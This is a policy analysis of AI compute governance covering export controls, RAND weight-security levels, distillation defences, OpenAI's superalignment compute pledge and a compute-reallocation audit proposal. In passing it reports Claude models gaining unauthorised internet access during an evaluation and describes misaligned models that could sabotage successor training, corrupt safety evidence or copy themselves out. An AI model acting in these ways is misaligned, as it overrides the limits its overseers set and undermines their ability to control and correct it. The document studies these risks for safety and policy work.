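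Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, in September after they disagreed over three bills in Congress, as Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* reports. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review certain export licences before the Commerce Department could approve them. Anthropic supported the bills, but ITI asked legislators to remove all three from the annual defence bill, saying they would hurt American companies in world markets. OpenAI had described export controls as a safety strategy in its blueprint three months before Anthropic left, but it may not support these bills.

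### The argument from keeping a lead

Why would a company worried about misaligned AI care so much about Chinese chip imports? Much of Anthropic's answer concerns authoritarian power. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for surveillance, repression and cyberattacks. But its 2028 paper also contains an argument about safety, which one can reconstruct in four steps:

1. Compute decides which country leads in AI.
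2. Export controls widen the lead of the country with more compute.
3. A longer lead gives the leader more time for safety.
4. The leader will use that time for safety.

Anthropic argues for the first three. It says much less about the fourth, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Anthropic cites scaling laws and the views of Chinese executives as evidence that compute decides who leads in AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has called the chip embargo his main constraint. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed twice as much computing power as American ones to get the same results, or up to four times as much when he included their less efficient use of data. Chhabra adds that computing power is the only area in which China lags meaningfully. China has plenty of AI researchers, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much electricity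 capacity as the United States.

Lehane's submission for OpenAI includes a rule of thumb that helps here, which is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. On that rule, a country with ten times the compute is a fixed step ahead, and the step doesn't grow unless the ratio does. The step can be converted into time. In its April 2025 comment, Anthropic cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American laboratories were multiplying their training compute by five every year. If that continued and nothing else differed between the two countries, then:

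lead in years = ln(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) ÷ ln 5

A fivefold compute advantage gives a lead of 12 months, and a 25-fold advantage gives 24 months. Anthropic's goal for 2028 is a lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study which estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if America tightened its export controls. By this formula, that would give a lead of 18 months, which is within Anthropic's range. The calculation is crude, though, because a country's total compute is not the same as the compute in its largest training run.

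The actual gap is much smaller. Anthropic put it at "at least several months" in May 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. By the same formula, a gap of three to seven months corresponds to an American advantage of only 1.5 to 2.6 times. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the real gap may be larger. But Anthropic also cites an analysis that Huawei will produce just 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. From that figure, one would expect Chinese developers to be years behind.

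Anthropic attributes the difference to workarounds by Chinese companies, which smuggle chips, rent them abroad, and use thousands of fraudulent accounts to train on the outputs of American models. By contrast, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, treats DeepSeek's rise as evidence that China can innovate despite the controls, according to comments reported by TechTarget.

The November rule will help settle whether Anthropic is right about the leaks. The Business Times reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access to Nvidia's chips entirely. If its releases do slow that much, Anthropic will have been largely right. Even so, compute is not all that matters, because chip controls alone won't prevent distillation, although Anthropic notes that it still takes some minimum number of chips.

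There is reasonable evidence that export controls slow China down. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese laboratories were tripling their training compute each year, while American laboratories were increasing theirs fivefold. If those rates held, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow by two thirds every year and more than quadruple in three years. Anthropic also points to slow progress in Chinese chips. Performance per watt rose by 14 percent between Huawei's 2019 chip and its 2024 successor, while Nvidia's rose by 167 percent between 2020 and 2024.

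The main American controls came in October 2022, so they cannot have started the Chinese slowdown, which Epoch AI dates to late 2021. Earlier restrictions on Huawei and on chipmaking machines may have contributed to it.

Critics also think controls can backfire. The Center for Data Innovation, as quoted by Just Security, argues that they hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". Others expect them to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. That is true, but the controls may still have added to the effort. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* raises a separate concern that middle-tier countries might gradually build their own systems to depend less on the United States. This objection applies much more to caps on countries like India or Poland than to refusing chips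 to China.

Anthropic argues that a lead over China would give time for safety. In a close race, it says, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks that China would negotiate more seriously about safety with a country that was well ahead, and that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

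These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse of Chinese models, but they provide little evidence about misalignment, which can arise in any country. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from an American company's agents.

The claim about pressure is stronger, but it treats the United States as a single competitor. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the few laboratories that lead the world are all American, but they would still be competing with each other. OpenAI gains no time from being two years ahead of Moonshot if it is only two weeks ahead of Google. A national lead gives a company time only if its domestic rivals also slow down, and export controls do not make them slow down.

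Denying compute may also intensify the race. Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping telling China's leaders in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" and seize the initiative in AI, and takes this as proof that the controls hit a weak point. It could equally be evidence that a government will put more into catching up if it believes its rival is trying to hold it back. Such a government may also distrust a safety agreement that would freeze its disadvantage. Anthropic predicts that a larger lead would bring China into negotiations, which is possible, but the company gives no example of this happening. In September 2026, when the gap was a matter of months, American and Chinese officials discussed notifying each other of AI incidents.

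The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that the leader will use the extra time for safety. Anthropic's paper says a long lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms, but the rest of its good scenario is mostly faster adoption, economic growth, exports and stronger cyber defences. The lead also keeps growing in that scenario, whereas it would shrink if companies used it for safety, because they would be going slower than they could.

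Amodei's plan for pacing does more to address this gap. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period uses a small but real part of a three-month lead, about a sixth. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models just after calling for pacing, which is evidence against their willingness to slow down. The export controls place no conditions on the companies they protect. Congress could add one, such as making access to new chips depend on the outside evaluations that Anthropic supports, but none of the 2025 submissions proposed this.

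### Would slowing down alone hand over the lead?

Developers often defend their pace with a related claim, that if they or their country slowed down alone, authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a pause. Whether he is right depends on how long the lead is and how much the leader slows. Suppose a rival keeps advancing at the leader's old speed. The table shows how many months the leader could spend at a reduced speed before the rival drew level:

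| Current lead | At three quarters of full speed | At half speed | Fully stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 months | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 18 months | 72 | 36 | 18 |

If a country led by three months, pausing for a year would clearly put its rival ahead. But many slowdowns are milder. Even with today's gap, American companies could work at three quarters of their speed for a year or more before China caught up. A lead of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's target, would allow three years at half speed.

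The assumption in the table is also too favourable to the rival. By Anthropic's account, Chinese laboratories stay close largely by copying American models and using them for research. If American companies stopped releasing better models, these laboratories would have nothing new to copy and would slow down too. Going beyond the frontier would also take more chips than Anthropic says they have. A moderate American slowdown therefore looks less dangerous the more one believes Anthropic's account of compute. Some risk remains, because algorithms can leak and China might find its own methods, but a company that considers export controls "incredibly successful" should be more willing than others to use the time they provide.

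The claim is stronger for a single company. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI or Google would benefit in the first few months, and no chip control would prevent that. This is a reason for coordination within the United States, which would not involve an authoritarian state.

### Taking the controls away

By the removal test, compute is central to Anthropic's geopolitical plan, but not to every part of its strategy. In that plan, Anthropic claims that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028. This claim depends on export controls, because Anthropic also writes that without limits on American chips, China would have had everything it needed to equal or surpass American AI.

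Anthropic's methods for training Claude to behave well, and its arrangements for evaluators to check the results, would work the same way if Alibaba could buy any chip it wanted, though there might be less time to use them. Pacing depends partly on export controls, because Amodei relies on them to keep America ahead during a slowdown. Without the controls, companies could still agree to slow down, but the agreement would probably have to be shorter or include China from the start.

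Export controls matter less to OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's blueprint would still include its assessments and government tests without them, and Google's 2025 submission treats them mainly as a matter of trade and national security. Under all three companies' plans, an American developer that had misjudged its own model could keep training it on as many chips as it could buy.

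## Securing model weights instead of limiting compute

Export controls deny rivals the chips to train a frontier model, but a rival who copies the finished model's weights doesn't need to train one. Frontier developers therefore count weight security among their main safeguards. An alignment-first plan relies on it, rather than on a compute limit, to keep the most dangerous models away from people who would misuse them.

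### What a thief saves

The standard work on the subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with a stolen copy could therefore generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the price of training GPT-4, which is as much text as the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example was trained on.

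The thief would also need the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND notes that an attacker might infer this from the weights. Once the thief has both, the developer can neither restrict nor monitor the copy. The thief can train away the model's refusals, and the stolen copy lacks the filters and account checks that the developer runs around its own.

Compute rules offer little help once someone has copied a model's weights. Copying a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train uses no training compute, so it can't cross a training-compute threshold or exceed a cap, and the few dozen chips needed to run the copy are easy to hide. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

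RAND also gives practical reasons for guarding the weights first. Much of the training data is public, and an engineer can memorize the architecture. The weights are easier to guard because they take up terabytes in a frontier model and few people need to read the file directly. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying the model would take about 23 days, which gives a security team time to notice. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits, because the same systems have to send answers to customers.

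### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and frontier developers, among others, and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
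| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

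Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Extra spending on one kind of defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen through a bribed employee or a forgotten copy.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A company that had implemented every SL4 measure could therefore still be unsure how safe its weights were. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

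Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, has since proposed a national effort to reach Security Level 5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims for that level by 2028 or 2029. The standard begins with buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan these years ahead.

### What the developers have committed to

Anthropic rates its protections on its own scale of AI Safety Levels. It has applied the third level, ASL-3, to its strongest models since May 2025, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving those protections. ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document. It does not cover attacks by sophisticated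 insiders or by states that exploit previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, including itself, is currently secure against such attackers.

ASL-3 falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3, which should also stop insiders. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard must stop, in what Anthropic (2026) calls a minor revision. It reasoned that the biological threat requires many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) is more likely to give them access than theft by one of the few employees capable of stealing the model. This argument works for lone terrorists, but a foreign government would need only one such employee.

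Anthropic has also dropped its most demanding promise, which was to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that earlier versions of the policy included this commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with one list of things it will do by itself and another of things the whole industry should do. One reason, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of the announcement, was that RAND had judged robust protection against states impossible for now, so Anthropic might be unable to meet its own higher levels alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

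The industry list calls for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard unilaterally. Its own plan at that point is to pursue ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its internal AI development, and test its models and safeguards.

Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If so, models that require SL4 could arrive months before Anthropic finishes its general security hardening, and at least a year before anyone reaches SL5. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It has built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the security would reduce productivity. In May it doubted that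 isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends security of about SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Earlier that year, the company warned that its adoption of such measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

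OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's security controls must meet a High standard before it releases a model with High capability. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate controls. OpenAI has treated leading models as High in biology since mid-2025, so by releasing them it has in effect claimed to meet its High standard. It doesn't translate that standard into a RAND level.

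Outsiders can't easily compare the three companies. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates the laboratories' actual security levels because nobody states them publicly. Anthropic's proposed federal law would help a little, but only after a theft. It would count unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, which Anthropic wants developers to report promptly.

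### The case for doing without a compute limit

These commitments suggest an argument that good security makes a general compute limit unnecessary:

- The greatest danger comes from the most capable models.
- Only a few companies can build those models.
- If the companies secure the weights, nobody else can get the models.
- The companies handle the models carefully.
- Governments therefore don't need to limit everyone's compute.

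Securing model weights is attractive because it mainly burdens companies whose models are dangerous, while a compute limit burdens anyone who wants to train a large model, even a harmless one. Weight security also needs no treaty. Some of the same measures work against a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company, since a limit on outgoing data applies no matter who or what is sending it.

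At present, though, the companies can't keep their weights from everyone. By Anthropic's own account, a capable state could probably steal them if it tried hard enough. The risk also grows with the number of companies. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of losing a frontier model in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of them would lose a model is 41 percent. (The 10 percent is an assumption, since nobody has a good estimate.)

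Partial security is still valuable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Because the contractors hadn't taken the weights, Anthropic could cut off their access, and it did so within 90 minutes of learning about it in April 2026.

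### Open-weight models

A company can lose its monopoly on a dangerous ability even if nobody steals its weights. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If a closed model became dangerously good at cyberattacks in January, an open-weight model that anyone could download would probably match it by August. RAND leaves open-weight models out of its analysis because there is no point in guarding one copy of weights that are already public.

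Weight security delays the spread of a dangerous ability by months but doesn't prevent it. The delay is useful, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent. It is less useful against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better detection take longer to develop than a software patch.

Unlike security, a compute cap that covered Chinese developers could stop them from training an open model at the dangerous level, at least until better algorithms made that level reachable within the cap. This would work only if China accepted the cap or someone enforced it. A cap on American companies alone would let the open models catch up sooner.

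The size of the gap also determines how much a theft matters. Stealing a model three months ahead of the best free one gains the thief three months. If export controls widened the gap to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, the model's weights would be worth far more to a Chinese laboratory, and Anthropic would need better security to protect them.

### Copying abilities and ideas

Distillation bypasses weight security because the copier trains its own model on answers that the original developer already sells. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists it among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

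*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts a distillation attack as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and really improves the copier's model at coding, cyberattacks or biology. If each transcript ran to 10,000 tokens, 10,000 of them would total 100 million tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that text would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1/150,000 of the compute used to train the model in the first place.

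Anthropic's main defence is to hide the most instructive part of the output. Customers see a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases much of what the main model writes between the steps of a task. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on real transcripts with and without them. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and cyberattacks, but the results in biology were mixed. As of August, they protected only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust". Anthropic also acknowledges that the harder it becomes to learn from a model's outputs, the more reason there is to steal its weights.

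A run that small would also fall below any plausible compute threshold. A cap would help only indirectly, by limiting how good a model the copier could start from.

RAND extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and found them "far harder to contain" than weights. These insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A developer can restrict access to one file much more easily than it can stop a researcher from taking her knowledge of how the model works to a competitor.

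Leaked ideas reduce the compute that others need to build the most capable models, which weakens the claim that only a few companies can build them. But anyone who learns an idea still needs chips to train a model, so limits on compute are much more useful against leaked ideas than against stolen weights. A plan that relied on security alone would have to protect both, and nobody has shown how to protect ideas without stopping researchers from talking to each other.

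### What security leaves the developer free to do

Even perfect security wouldn't stop the company that built a model from using it to help develop a more dangerous successor. Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased model, which it calls Model 2, "heavily" in its own work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Anthropic expects misaligned AI to pose a sabotage risk first inside major AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors and with evidence about their own safety. Keeping outsiders away from the weights does not address this risk. The company recommends monitoring and restricting models internally and, in the most advanced cases, placing controls on every employee "up to and including the company's CEO". These measures belong to AI control and corporate governance, and a company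 could secure its weights very well without either.

Models can also do harm without their weights being stolen. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company was running the models without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and that a mistake in an outside firm's test environment let them reach the internet. The argument against a compute limit relies heavily on the assumption that developers are careful, and weight security provides no evidence that they are.

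### Why a slowdown needs security

A more modest argument for weight security still holds despite these objections. Any slowdown, including one based on limiting compute, depends on secure weights because a stolen model can end the slowdown at once.

A country with an 18-month lead could work at half speed for three years. But if its rival steals its best model on the first day, it loses most of that lead, and its companies have to speed up again or fall behind. Anthropic's policy says that if the company has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. A successful theft could therefore release Anthropic from its promise to wait.

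A cap on training compute also requires securing model weights. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but models trained with a hundred times as much compute would already exist. Anyone who stole one would have a system that the treaty bars everyone from building, and could run it and improve it with further training while using much less compute than the treaty allows.

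How much security a slowdown needs depends on who takes part. Anthropic notes that developers under a credible common safety regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both accepted a limit and could verify it, each would have less to gain by stealing from the other, and SL3 or SL4 might be enough against everyone else. A country that slowed down alone would need to withstand a top-priority operation by its main rival. That level of security is defined as SL5, and no developer has reached it.

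## Shares of compute promised to safety research

A slowdown makes AI safer only if researchers use the extra time, and many of them need compute to do so. They train models to try out alignment methods, and they run AI systems that monitor or test other ones. OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it promised safety research a fifth of the compute it had secured by then. By May 2024 it had disbanded the team at the centre of the pledge.

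### OpenAI's 20 percent

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, announced a team that would try to work out how to align superintelligence within four years. They wrote that they had no way to control such a system or stop it from going rogue. Existing alignment methods relied on people to judge a model's behavior, and would stop working once models were much smarter than the people judging them.

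OpenAI's team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then scale it up with "vast amounts of compute". Other AI systems would help to evaluate its work during training. The team would search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests caught them. The plan needed a lot of chips because, if it worked, OpenAI could do more alignment research just by using more of them.

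OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The percentage applied to compute the company had secured by mid-2023, not to any it secured later. OpenAI promised the compute to the problem rather than specifically to the new team, which it called its "chief basic research bet" while expecting many other teams to contribute. Leike's summary, quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), was that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which omits the words "secured to date". In an October update for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) wrote only that it "plan[ned]" to dedicate the compute.

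The qualification matters because AI companies' compute grows fast. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, the company would have 81 times as much after four years, and a fifth of the 2023 stock would be about 0.25 percent of the total.

It was also unclear how much of the 2023 stock the researchers would get each year. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of it in the last year. Suppose OpenAI's 2023 chips did 100 units of work a year, and its total tripled at the start of each later year. The last two columns show what share of all its compute the first two readings would give to alignment:

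| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

A fifth of all OpenAI's compute for four years would have been 800 units, ten times the more generous reading in the table and forty times the less generous one. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Still, even 5 units a year would have been a lot for a team of about 25 people in 2023.

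### What the team received

According to six people familiar with its work, the team never received close to 20 percent, however the pledge is interpreted. Kahn reports that its share of OpenAI's regular compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, was far smaller. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

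Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Leike resigned in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever's departure became public. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other work.

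Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical work on making future ones safe. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike said much the same under his own name. It is less clear whether OpenAI has broken the pledge as written. The four years run until July 2027, and alignment work by other teams counts. Under the reading that requires the least compute, OpenAI would have to use only about 0.5 percent of its compute over the period on aligning superintelligence, and it may well be doing so. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI gave no formula for the pledge and published no accounts.

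### What Anthropic has measured

In October 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and about twenty other researchers called on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A share of the budget grows with the company, unlike a share of the chips it has in a single year. But a budget also pays for salaries, so a company could meet this target by hiring people without giving them enough chips.

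In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 percent of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent. If Bengio and Hinton's target applied to compute, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share more than fivefold to meet it.

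The 6 percent covers a single week, leaves out the chips that serve customers, and depends on what Anthropic counted as safety. It is still much more informative than Amodei's statement the same month that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies agree to pace frontier development. Unlike OpenAI, it has not promised a minimum share of compute for safety, though it mentions reserving compute for safety as one use for such figures.

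A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave compute information as an example of commercially sensitive material that the company can't fully publish. Outside evaluators, starting with METR, would see this information and report their conclusions. The auditors that OpenAI and Google are due to hire under the White House Accord could also check the share of compute that goes to safety, if the companies let them see the records.

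### Taking the chips from customers or from research

A company that wants to give safety more compute has to take it from something else or buy more. In Gan's model, a regulator who wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe during a rapid advance in AI can take chips from customers or from capability research. Taking them from research delays new capabilities and gives safety knowledge more time to build up, while taking them from customers causes no delay.

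In Gan's baseline, taking chips from customers early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent with a lower initial estimate of the danger. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. If that is right, a developer could get nearly all the benefit without slowing its capability research.

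The result depends a good deal on the set-up. Gan's regulator may delay each capability only up to a deadline, which rules out long slowdowns. A 51 percent chance of catastrophe is also too high for a safety budget alone to be enough. Gan finds little disadvantage in committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how well safety research will work, except when safety work also advances capability, as a lot of real safety research does.

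### From a safety budget to a limit

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project want to take the chips from capability research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute and then move much of it away from improving their models. They published the plan on 17 November, and it contains the following example:

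| Use of compute | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64 | 19 |
| Customer traffic that the company also trains on | 2 | 1 |
| Other service to customers | 19 | 51 |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The capabilities total, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. Most of the chips go to customers so that the company can earn money from them, which is the opposite of what Gan's regulator does.

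In the first column, other R&D, which includes safety research, is about 6 percent of all R&D, close to Anthropic's figure for safety in July. In the second column it is 37 percent, a little above the third that Bengio and Hinton wanted. The share rises so much mainly because capability research has shrunk by 70 percent, while other R&D has less than tripled.

The company could reach the one-third target without any such cut by adding 28 units of compute for safety to the 100 units it has, leaving its 64 units of capability research unchanged. A minimum for safety is therefore a spending commitment that a growing company can meet with its next order of chips. A maximum for capability research is more restrictive, because the company would need 330 units in total, more than three times what it has, to keep its original 66 units under a 20 percent cap.

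If the company's compute tripled every year, it would be back to 66 units of capability research after about 13 months. Without the cap, it would have more than three times as many by then. The cap would keep the company roughly a year behind where it would otherwise be, but would not stop its growth.

This broadly matches the proposal's own forecast. In a post of the same title on their group's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. They also stress that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

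Compute is central to this proposal by the removal test, because nothing else in it slows anyone down. The proposal differs from the compute caps that treaty advocates want, because a company may own any number of chips and train a model of any size, provided capability work stays within its share of compute.

### Logging, sorting and auditing

Dean and Larsen start with a log of everything a company's chips do. Each entry records the hours of chip time, the type of chip and who started the job. For research jobs, it also records the code, the datasets and any AI agent that launched the job. For models in use, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, to add them up.

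Next, people and AI systems sort the jobs into capabilities and everything else. The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error. An outside auditor checks them. The company also describes about 30 projects that it did not class as capabilities, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked.

A sample of thirty is reasonable for catching large deceptions. If a tenth of the compute in this category went to capability research, the chance of sampling at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent for one report and 91 percent over four reports. Someone would still have to recognise from the company's description that the project was mislabelled.

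Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry a penalty. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect this to make chief executives check their own companies more carefully, because they would not want to sign a false account by accident.

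The paper argues that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a real limit would have strong reasons to evade it. It argues that extra auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure. If that means 6 percent of total compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might really be using 26 percent, which is still far below 66 percent. The error matters more under a tighter cap. With a limit of 5 percent, it would let a company more than double its capability research.

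They worry most about two of the loopholes they admit. A company could have capability work done on outside computers that its log doesn't cover, or it could classify capability work as something else. Neither requires an outright lie, since staff under pressure to meet a target will tend to resolve doubtful cases in the company's favour. Executives might also deceive the auditor, and employees might deceive the executives. Some customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations. The log would show how many tokens they used but not what for, so this usage might be a convenient place to hide research.

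AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier paper from August 2026, suggests rules to stop companies from using outsiders to get around a limit. Companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Otherwise, a company could let a friendly customer generate training data with its model and send back the best of it. Even with those rules, researchers could prepare data before a limit began, and people would keep finding ways to run models with less compute.

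### Research that improves both safety and capability

Computing jobs are hardest to classify as safety research when they make models both safer and more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's ratings of its answers. Alignment researchers developed it to make models follow people's wishes, and it also helped to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

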